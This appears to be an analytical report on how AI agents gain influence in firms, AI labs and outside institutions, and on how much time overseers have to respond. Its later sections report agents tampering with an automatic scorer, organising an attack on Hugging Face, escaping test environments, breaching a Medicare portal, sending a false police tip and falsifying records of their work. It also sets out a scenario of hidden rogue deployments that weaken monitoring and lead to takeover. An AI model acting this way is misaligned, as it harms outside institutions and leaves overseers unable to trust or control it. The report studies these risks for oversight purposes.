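Firms that build agents for others to use show more signs of caution. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people working on 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. They found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 74% were evaluated mainly by people. Teams gave up some capability to keep agents controllable. They often began with internal users, where mistakes mattered less, and some kept old models running because switching to a newer one could break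 a working agent.

Most of the survey's respondents came through professional networks and events for agent builders, so they were probably more advanced than average. The study ended in November 2025, so ten steps may no longer be the usual limit. But the reason for a limit remains, since reliability was the builders' biggest difficulty.

Experience can also make people trust an agent sooner than the evidence justifies. Suppose an agent has run 200 commands without an accident. If accidents are independent and happen at rate p, the chance of seeing none is

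(1 − p)²⁰⁰

An agent that causes an accident on 1.5% of commands still has a 5% chance of completing 200 commands without one. A user with a clean record of 200 commands therefore can't confidently rule out an accident rate of one in 70. To be 95% confident that an agent wrongly refuses fewer than one claim in 10,000, an insurer would need about 30,000 correct decisions in a row, all properly checked. Much of the overhang for small edits that a programmer can undo is probably due to users being slow to trust agents. But a few months of good experience is weak evidence about rare, serious errors, so caution about those is still prudent.

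### Writing code and releasing it

Even when an agent works without interruption, people may limit its influence by deciding what to do with its output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

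The table gives the effects on weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while the agents write and edit code alongside the developer. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for others to review changes before they enter the main version.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working with the developer |
|---|---|---|
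| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Together with the other tools, agents that work unattended led to 17.3 times as many lines of code and 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor g and people put in the same effort as before, their estimates from autocomplete imply that output at the next stage grows by a factor of

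(0.75 × g⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 43%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 59%, because extra code is a poor substitute for the people who have to handle it. Five stages later, releases would be up by about 9%. Agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests they also help with some of the later work.

Human review is one of these limits, but the study doesn't separate it from testing, fixing or deciding when to publish. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer thinks some bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI still does badly. Better models would remove those bottlenecks even if nobody trusted agents more. The study's data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

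The number of releases also doesn't measure how much of each release an agent wrote. Developers changed about 8.4 times as many lines and made 1.2 times as many releases, so they changed roughly seven times as many lines per release. The true increase is probably smaller, because agents write wordy code and some of it never reaches a release. But if reviewers spend as long on each release as before, they have much less time for each line. Agents' influence over what is in releases may therefore be growing much faster than the number of releases.

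### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Many code changes written by agents have no recorded review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no review, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%.

Agents look less supervised than people in these figures, but much of the difference arises because they work on different projects. The next table covers only projects that had pull requests from both.

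| Recorded review | Pull requests by agents | Pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| By AI only | 41% | 35% |
| By people and AI | 24% | 14% |
| By people only | 6% | 17% |

A person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But about 26% of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a fault, compared with 2% on the people's work. Even when no review was recorded, the developer who gave the agent its task may have checked the result carefully first.

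When people do review AI-generated code, it seems to take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Relying on automated reviewers alone has not worked as well so far. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects accepted 45% of the agents' pull requests that only automated tools had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The lower rate could mean that the automated reviews were poor, or that nobody cared enough about those changes to look at them.

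Experiments give a better idea of what reviewers miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes its code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects and still felt very confident, because they ran general checks that couldn't have revealed them.

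In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said they stopped paying attention once they knew the AI was doing a good job. Another said that an invented reference "snapped me out of it". Agents that fail less often will give users fewer such reminders to pay attention.

Clearer displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Other changes may help more, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that how much people over-rely on automated systems seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

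How much review an agent needs also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An insurer with five reviewers could supervise about a third more claims with the second system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by looking only at finished work, and should supervise agents while they act. That may catch more errors, but it takes more of the reviewers' time.

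### Agents before rules

Each firm also has to decide which actions need a reviewer. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) concludes that agents are spreading faster than leaders can redesign work and settle who may decide what. For the report, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG surveyed 2,102 people in 116 countries. By spring 2025, 35% said their organisations had adopted agents, and another 44% said theirs planned to do so soon.

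"Adopted" overstates how far some of these firms have gone. BCG's announcement of the results (2025) describes the same 35% as "already exploring" agents. The survey also measured how fast agents spread much more directly than how fast firms changed their rules. BCG sells advice on such changes, so it has a reason to find that firms need them.

Only 10% of respondents agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority in their organisation, but 35% expected them to have it within three years. Ransbotham and colleagues call this a 250% increase in authority. The increase is in the share of respondents who report or expect some authority, and it doesn't show which decisions AI would make, such as approving holiday requests or refusing mortgages.

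Work may already be changing faster than the rules. In a later BCG survey of over 11,000 workers, described in Consultancy.com.au's *BCG* (2026), 47% said they spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. At an insurer, for example, claims handlers could end up supervising agents before the insurer has decided whether the head of claims, the IT department or the handlers themselves may raise an agent's payment limit.

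### Which limits wear away

Approval of routine steps seems to decline fastest, because it is slow and tedious and because in software people can often test or undo the result. Limits on how long an agent may run will probably loosen for the same reasons. People seem to keep making decisions about goals and plans for longer, judging by how many plans Claude Code's users reject.

Limits on irreversible actions look more durable, partly because companies can build them into the product. Auto mode singles out such actions for blocking, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. These limits are easier to build for software work than for other work, because a program can recognise a command that deletes a database more easily than a letter that wrongly refuses a flood claim.

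Firms have also kept a person involved in regulated decisions so far. Chandra Kapireddy, who used to lead AI work at the American bank Truist, told Ransbotham and colleagues that he didn't think any financial firm let AI affect decisions about customers without a human in the loop. This largely fits the British regulators' survey, in which almost no firm let agents act with little human involvement. But a firm can keep a human in the loop and still let the agent decide if that person approves every recommendation at a glance.

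A court will hold an insurer as responsible for its agent's ten-thousandth refusal as for its first. This liability encourages insurers to be careful, but they can become less careful if two years pass without a lawsuit, even if the only reason is that nobody has traced their agents' mistakes.

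## How agents gain influence without being absorbed

An insurer can limit its agent's actions, and a court can hold the insurer responsible for them, but both safeguards depend on the insurer having decided to use an agent. Agents can also gain influence when employees use AI without asking, when a supplier adds an agent to software the firm already runs, or when a new company built around AI takes customers from an older one. AI companies can use agents in their own research without buying anything. In 2026, agents also acted on several institutions that had never adopted them.

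### Employees who don't ask

Unsanctioned use, often called shadow AI, is the use of AI at work without the organisation's approval. It bypasses acquisition by the organisation, the security review and any discussion of what the AI may decide. For example, a claims handler needs only a phone to copy a disputed flood claim into her personal AI account. If she follows the answer, the AI has in effect decided the claim on her authority, but the file will show only her name.

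This kind of use is hard to count. Chatterji and colleagues used OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, but these left out personal accounts. Employers don't know what their staff type into their own phones.

Bonney and colleagues' analysis of the US Census Bureau's survey gives a rough minimum of 9% for the share of employment in firms that reported no use of AI in any business function in the winter of 2025–26 but had staff who used it for their own tasks. Some of these firms may have been happy for their staff to use chatbots, and whoever filled in the form must have known about the use. The figure misses use that employees hide from their managers, including at firms that provide an approved tool.

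Unsanctioned use probably gives chatbots more influence than agents, because very few people with personal accounts use OpenAI's Codex agent. A claims handler's personal agent also can't normally open the insurer's claims system, so she has to copy each file in and each answer out. If that takes three minutes a claim, copying for all 20 of her daily claims would take an hour. She will probably use the agent only for difficult claims, where she is least able to tell whether its answer is wrong.

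Her manager may not notice either. If 30 experienced handlers consult the same model, they may all misread the same policy exclusion in the same way, and a manager who compared their decisions would then see them agree.

The insurer can block AI websites or threaten to dismiss people who use them. It can also offer an approved tool, which would at least leave a record. But if the lawyers take eight months to review that tool, a personal subscription remains the handlers' only quick way to clear their files during that time. Organisational friction can therefore delay the agent that the insurer would supervise while encouraging the use of AI that it can't see.

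### Agents that arrive in existing software

An organisation that signed up for ChatGPT Enterprise in January 2024 bought a chatbot. OpenAI has since added Codex, an agent, to the same package, so customers can start using it without going through procurement again. Customers still made little use of Codex in the records that Chatterji and colleagues studied, which end in March 2026.

Suppliers can have a larger effect by changing a default. Few people used ChatGPT's thinking models until OpenAI made ChatGPT select them automatically, and most Claude Code users would probably still be approving commands one by one if Anthropic hadn't switched them to auto mode. Unlike an optional agent, a new default doesn't need someone to find a use for it and takes effect unless someone turns it off.

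The company that makes the insurer's claims software could add an agent that recommends a decision on every new claim. A year later, it could let the agent approve small claims unless an administrator objected. The software already holds the policies and claim files, so nobody would need to spend months connecting the agent to them. The insurer would skip acquisition and much of the engineering, and could reach exploitation, the last of Zahra and George's steps, before anyone there understood how the agent makes decisions. The security review done when the insurer bought the software would not have covered the agent.

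If 300 insurers use that software, all of them could receive the more powerful agent on the same day. Firms normally adopt a technology at different times, which limits the damage from early mistakes and lets later adopters learn from them. Changing the software's default removes this protection, and an average adoption lag calculated from past purchases would not predict the change.

Administrators can slow this down by refusing the change, and suppliers can give large customers time to review it, as Anthropic did with auto mode. Suppliers also have reasons to be careful, since an agent that wrongly refused claims at 300 insurers could expose its maker to 300 lawsuits. It is hard to tell how often suppliers introduce agents this way, because most adoption surveys don't count agents separately or record who decided to install them.

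### New firms built around AI

A start-up doesn't have to fit agents into an existing organisation. From the beginning, it can write its rules in a form that agents can use and hire people to supervise them. It therefore largely avoids the transformation that the older insurer finds so difficult.

Kim and Koning (2026) compared such "AI-native" start-ups with similar firms. According to Chatterji and colleagues' summary, the AI-native firms are smaller, have fewer layers of management and employ a larger proportion of engineers. A firm with few managers has fewer people who can delay an agent or object to what it does. The larger proportion of engineers suggests that these firms still depend on people who understand the technology. But a firm's size and structure don't show how much authority it gives its agents, or whether it will take customers from competitors.

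Displacement can also be slow. In one of the faster cases on record, the New York Stock Exchange's competitors increased their share of trading in the stocks listed there from 20.9% to 74.9% between January 2005 and October 2009. A logistic curve fitted to these two figures has a slope of about 0.51 per year, almost the same as the slope for American firms' adoption of AI. At that rate, new firms with 1% of a market would need about nine years to win half of it.

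The comparison may even overstate how quickly newcomers can win business. Not all of the exchange's competitors were new, and American regulators had just changed the rules in favour of electronic trading. A dealer can also send an order to a different market within a second, while most people think about changing their insurer once a year at most. If an established insurer lost a tenth of its remaining customers every year, all to an insurer run by agents, it would still have half its customers after six and a half years.

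New insurers also need capital and a licence, so regulators can question them before their agents settle any claims, while employees with personal subscriptions face no such check.

A start-up can gain influence faster by selling to established insurers than by competing with them. If ten insurers each paid it to handle their small claims, its AI agents could decide a large share of such claims across the market in the time it takes to sign ten contracts. Customers wouldn't have to switch insurers, and a survey might find that none of the ten insurers used AI agents.

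### AI companies' own research

An AI company skips the acquisition stage because it builds the agents itself. Assimilation is also much easier because the people who know what an agent can do work in the same building. These agents are used in AI development, so any influence they gain there may carry over into the models that everyone else uses later.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured how much the company's own researchers relied on agents. Until June, the agents together ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Running time is a poor measure of influence, though, because an agent that monitors a training run for eight hours may have nothing to report.

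In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on how often agents finished the tasks researchers gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) compares them with figures from Anthropic.

| Estimate | Earlier | Later |
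|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished without help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: tasks of four to eight human hours that agents finished without help | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic: AI research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

The success rate of OpenAI's agents varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

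This unevenness makes the rise from 23% to 46% harder to interpret. Suppose researchers gave agents one monitoring task for every nine of the harder coding tasks. At those success rates, the agents would finish about 30% of the total. If researchers then gave them equal numbers of each, the agents would finish 52% without improving at either. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegated. Such a change could still increase agents' influence, because researchers who have learned which jobs agents do reliably can hand over more of them.

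Anthropic's figure is the share of work that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of the task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude itself made some of the ratings. The share rose from 1% to 26% in six months, which on a logistic curve is a slope of about 7 per year, compared with about 0.5 for the share of American firms using AI. The two slopes measure different things, and a rise from almost nothing always looks steep, but the ratings would have to be enormously wrong to account for a fourteenfold difference. This is good evidence that very little of the delay elsewhere is because companies need time to get used to the technology, and that a company can hand over a lot of work within months if it has the knowledge, the access and the motive.

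AI research seems to be moving faster. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup, though it had no control group.

### What still slows AI companies

OpenAI maintains that "humans are still central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In its September account, the company said that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

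The same report found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. This is weak evidence of human control, because an agent needs far less text to recommend an experiment than to write the code for it.

Interviews with the researchers are more informative. They complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". According to The Rundown AI, they credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training that recent OpenAI model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage over AI in producing ideas. So agents had started to affect what OpenAI worked on as well as how quickly it worked.

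People also have to check what agents produce. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that relied on it, and it revised 14 more. A similar mistake in AI research could affect a long series of experiments before anyone traced it, because few experiments come with a proof that someone can check line by line.

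Computing power is another limit, but restricting one model can leave the total amount of research almost unchanged. In August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI restricted it to more secure research systems. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction did what OpenAI intended for Astra, but it did little to slow AI research in general.

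A broader restriction had more effect. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems and temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on the latest models it planned to release. An AI company can stop its agents when it notices a problem and is willing to accept the disruption.

Stopping agents will become harder as people lose the habit of doing the work themselves. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team ended its sessions to spend the time on other improvements. This saves time, but fewer researchers learn from colleagues how the systems fail.

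### Institutions that never adopted the agent

An agent that acts on an outside institution skips all four steps of absorption. It can act even if the institution has no interest in AI or has decided against it.

The most serious known case of 2026 affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, without some of the safeguards it applies to released products. The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they organised an attack on Hugging Face over several days through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators.

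The investigators found that most of the agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it, because other agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. OpenAI (2026) had initially said that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Companies use tests like this to decide what a model is capable of and which safeguards it needs, so an agent that can change its own score has some influence over those decisions, even if nobody has let it take part in them.

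Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several company credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It removed the agents, rebuilt the affected systems and informed the police. OpenAI later found that its agents had gained access to accounts on four other online services during the same incident.

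In June, an OpenAI agent had also got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website with data about the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody believed at that stage that the agent had obtained personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The government ordered a forensic investigation (Open Magazine, *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, 2026) and complained that OpenAI had taken months to tell it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

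Anthropic reported in October that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it had no known effect on an investigation.

Police tip sites let strangers influence an investigation, and requiring proof that each of them is human would put off some witnesses. Insurers, courts and planning authorities also have to accept claims, filings and objections from people they don't know. Agents can use these channels without breaking into anything. The institutions' only protection is to examine submissions carefully, which becomes harder if agents can send thousands of plausible documents for very little money.

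These incidents may be a small part of the total. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general says were at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. The number comes from one side in a lawsuit and doesn't show how many escapes affected anyone else.

Agents on this route are slowed by the security of the institutions they reach and the controls of the companies that run them. Absorptive capacity matters here too, because it can help an organisation use AI to defend itself. Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with AI, and used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Its staff first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their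 own machines.

An insurer or a government department might not have had staff who could do that over a weekend. Low absorptive capacity delays the influence of an organisation's own agents but may increase the influence of agents run by others.

### Brief effects and lasting control

None of these incidents shows agents taking lasting control of an outside institution. An agent has lasting control of a process if it keeps determining the outcome after people have had a reasonable chance to notice and stop it. At Hugging Face, the agents moved through internal systems for a weekend before the company removed them. The Philadelphia tip had no known effect. In Australia, an agent obtained files that the government had not published. The copying can't be undone, but it gave the agent no control over how Medicare works. A brief intrusion can still do permanent damage if it exposes medical records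 or destroys data that has no backup.

OpenAI's own systems are a closer case. Greenblatt notes that, by the company's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its systems continued past the week in July that the investigators examined. Agents had therefore been acting without permission in a consequential process for roughly two months. But they don't seem to have determined which models OpenAI trained or released, and OpenAI was able to shut down the service they were using.

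This is harder to be sure of because some agents tried to falsify the record. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained deliberately false accounts of what an agent had done. The examples they found were small tests that were easy to notice, and better ones would have been harder to find. The agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Still, anyone relying on the same records could have been misled.

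METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, had already concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. For the report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), another of the investigators, gives a personal view that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. Cotra expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to set up a hidden deployment that could last inside an AI company. The agents might then weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models, while the company kept handing them more of its work. Eventually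 they could control how the company develops AI.

Each of those steps depends on people not noticing what is happening, and OpenAI's shutdown in July shows that discovery can still end it. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because agents trying very hard to finish a task may find it useful to communicate or hide information. That could be true of the July agents, but an agent that keeps its access only because access helps with its tasks would still be difficult to remove if it had learned to hide. Cotra's stronger point is that these agents made little effort to avoid human investigators, so how easily people discovered them is a poor guide to the next case.

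Cotra's scenario combines an intrusion with ordinary delegation, and the delegation makes the agents' control last. Hugging Face wanted the agents out as soon as it found them, but an AI company that discovers a problem with agents doing a quarter of its research has to weigh the danger against losing them. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the company's best agents for three months.

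## When delay gives overseers usable time

If an AI company, a regulator or an insurer's board takes a month to decide whether to stop AI agents, the agents have another month of influence. Slow adoption therefore protects people only if overseers can notice a problem, decide what to do and act before hard-to-reverse influence is gained through the quickest route open to the agents.

### The margin on each route

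For each route by which agents gain influence, the overseers' margin is

M = T − (n + d + a)

Overseers can act in time if, after an agent's release, they can notice a problem, decide on a response and put it into effect before the agent's influence by a given route becomes hard to reverse.

Suppose insurers take 24 months to give a new agent formal authority over claims, but claims handlers come to rely on it within three months through personal accounts. The agent misreads a common flood exclusion. The insurance regulator needs five months to notice the error, four to agree on a rule and three to bring the rule into force, a total of 12 months.

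| Route | Months until influence is hard to reverse | Months the regulator needs | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal adoption | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Unsanctioned use | 3 | 12 | −9 |

Handlers will have relied on the agent for nine months before the rule takes effect, even though official adoption alone would suggest that the regulator had a year to spare. If the agent influences 200 flood claims a month, it will have influenced 1,800 by then, and the files don't show which ones.

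More delay inside the insurers would not help. If their lawyers doubled the wait for formal adoption to 48 months, the margin on that route would rise to 36 months, but the margin on unsanctioned use would stay at minus nine months. An approved tool that recorded its answers would help more, because the insurers could then find the affected claims and reopen them.

The example also favours the regulator by assuming that noticing a fault takes five months on either route. Hidden use probably takes much longer to notice.

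### What overseers can do with the time

Overseers get some of this time before any organisation starts to absorb an agent. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes about "adaptation buffers". *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes these as the time between when an AI capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues that making the most of these buffers is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

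An adaptation buffer and an adoption lag add up only for some users. Suppose an agent becomes widely available nine months after its developer first demonstrates it. If insurers then take 24 months to authorise it, their regulator has 33 months to prepare. A fraudster who wants to use the same agent to forge photographs of water damage doesn't need an organisation's approval, so the regulator has only nine months to prepare for that fraud. The developer can use the agent in its own research before showing it to anyone, which leaves no buffer for that use.

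In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) explain what a society could do with the time that delay provides. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They think that controlling which systems exist and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also block good uses. So they recommend measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. One harm they use as an example is loss of control to AI decision-makers.

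For claims agents, a regulator might require human review before insurers refuse an injury claim, make them recheck a random sample of other decisions, and give customers an easy way to reopen a refused claim. If the regulator does none of this during a 24-month delay, the same agent will do about as much harm when it arrives as it would have done without the delay.

Several features of a rollout make it easier to use the time well.

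| Feature | How it helps overseers | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible rollout | They notice problems sooner | The insurer tells the regulator before its agent starts refusing claims |
| Staged permissions | They see small mistakes before large ones | The agent settles claims under £1,000 for a year before it handles larger ones |
| Reversibility | They can still correct a mistake they notice late | Customers have two years to reopen a refused claim |
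| Incident reporting | They learn from other organisations' mistakes | The insurer reports the misread flood exclusion to the regulator, which warns its rivals |
| Staff who still know the process | They can switch the agent off without stopping the work | Experienced handlers take over the claims |

Staged permissions help only if each stage lasts long enough for overseers to discover its mistakes. If a typical appeal against a refused claim takes ten months and the insurer raises its agent's limit every three months, it will have raised the limit three times before it learns how the first appeals ended. The insurer would look cautious while making those decisions without the evidence the stages were meant to provide.

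Sharing incident reports can shorten the wait for evidence. If a fault comes to light about once every ten months at a typical insurer, thirty insurers that use the same agent and share their reports would get about three warnings a month. Insurers may not want to tell competitors about their mistakes, so a regulator might have to collect the reports and remove the names.

Knowledgeable staff matter most after someone has noticed a problem. An insurer could spot a fault in an AI agent within a day and still have to leave it running if too few experienced claims handlers remain.

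### Friction slows overseers too

Government departments also have to choose AI products, check their security and train people to use them. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, and that a growing gap would leave it unable to respond effectively to the gravest threats from AI.

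The volume of records alone could cause this. Suppose an insurer's agent produces a million records a year and an inspector needs five minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take about 83,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 50 full-time inspectors. A regulator with good AI tools could screen every record and have people review the suspicious ones. Without such tools, it would have to rely on a small sample.

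The US government has made some progress since Vaintrob wrote. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had accelerated, but a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of the use. The progress helps little if the agency responsible for a particular risk is small.

Friction that slows insurers and the regulator equally can still leave overseers worse off. If both took 50% longer, formal adoption would take 36 months and the regulator would need 18, so the margin on that route would grow from 12 months to 18. But handlers with personal accounts would be as quick as before, so the margin on their route would fall from minus nine months to minus 15.

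The government isn't always the slow party. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, the Australian parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses these messages to reconstruct who knew what and when.

| Step | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
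| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard | 19 September | 92 |

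OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, then took about another month to tell the agency. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency could have been faster, but even if it had told the prime minister within an hour of receiving the email, he would still have heard nearly three months after the breach.

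Philadelphia's police had a similar complaint about the false tip that Claude sent them in July. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Some incidents take much longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts for such cases had missed some of the relevant ones. Staff came across the missed transcripts while assembling material to share with METR.

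An outside review helped uncover an incident that Anthropic's own search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine, and this turned up no further cases as serious as the original four. No human team could have read that many, but a company that relies on a model to find that model's own misbehaviour also needs to know what the model would miss.

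### The race to fix PHP

Overseers and defenders can act within hours when the danger is obvious. In October 2026, website owners learned of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Security researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

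According to accounts collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), word of the flaws leaked over the next few days, before a fix was ready, and some websites went offline as a precaution. PHP's developers released the fixes on 21 October, but Amazon's security staff later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the release.

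For those four days, the margin was negative for every website owner, even the well-run ones. After that, it depended on how long each owner's friction delayed installing the fix. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. An insurer that followed the normally sensible practice of testing each software update for two weeks before installing it would have left its website exposed when attackers were most active.

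The alternatives to upgrading were poor. One suggested stopgap blocked the type of web request that carries file uploads, so an insurer's customers could not have sent photographs of burst pipes. A PHP developer said upgrading was the only real mitigation. Upgrading was hardest for owners of old systems, because the emergency release covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, while the flaws reportedly went back to version 5. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions.

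Even so, the defenders seem to have done fairly well at first. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported successful mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The danger was widely publicised, and website owners could install a fix that day. An insurance regulator would have neither a public warning nor a ready fix if agents were gradually refusing more valid claims.

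### Whether current oversight is fast enough

Agents seem to be gaining influence fastest inside AI companies, so oversight there has the least time to work. The main American arrangement is an accord between President Trump and six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies signed it in September 2026 without any dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to in December.

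| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | January 2027 |

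These deadlines are short by government standards, but they are mostly deadlines for starting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If an audit takes six months, its findings will arrive at the end of June 2027. Claude went from leading under 1% of Anthropic's research and development work to leading 26% in six months, so the audit's description of the company could be out of date by the time it arrives.

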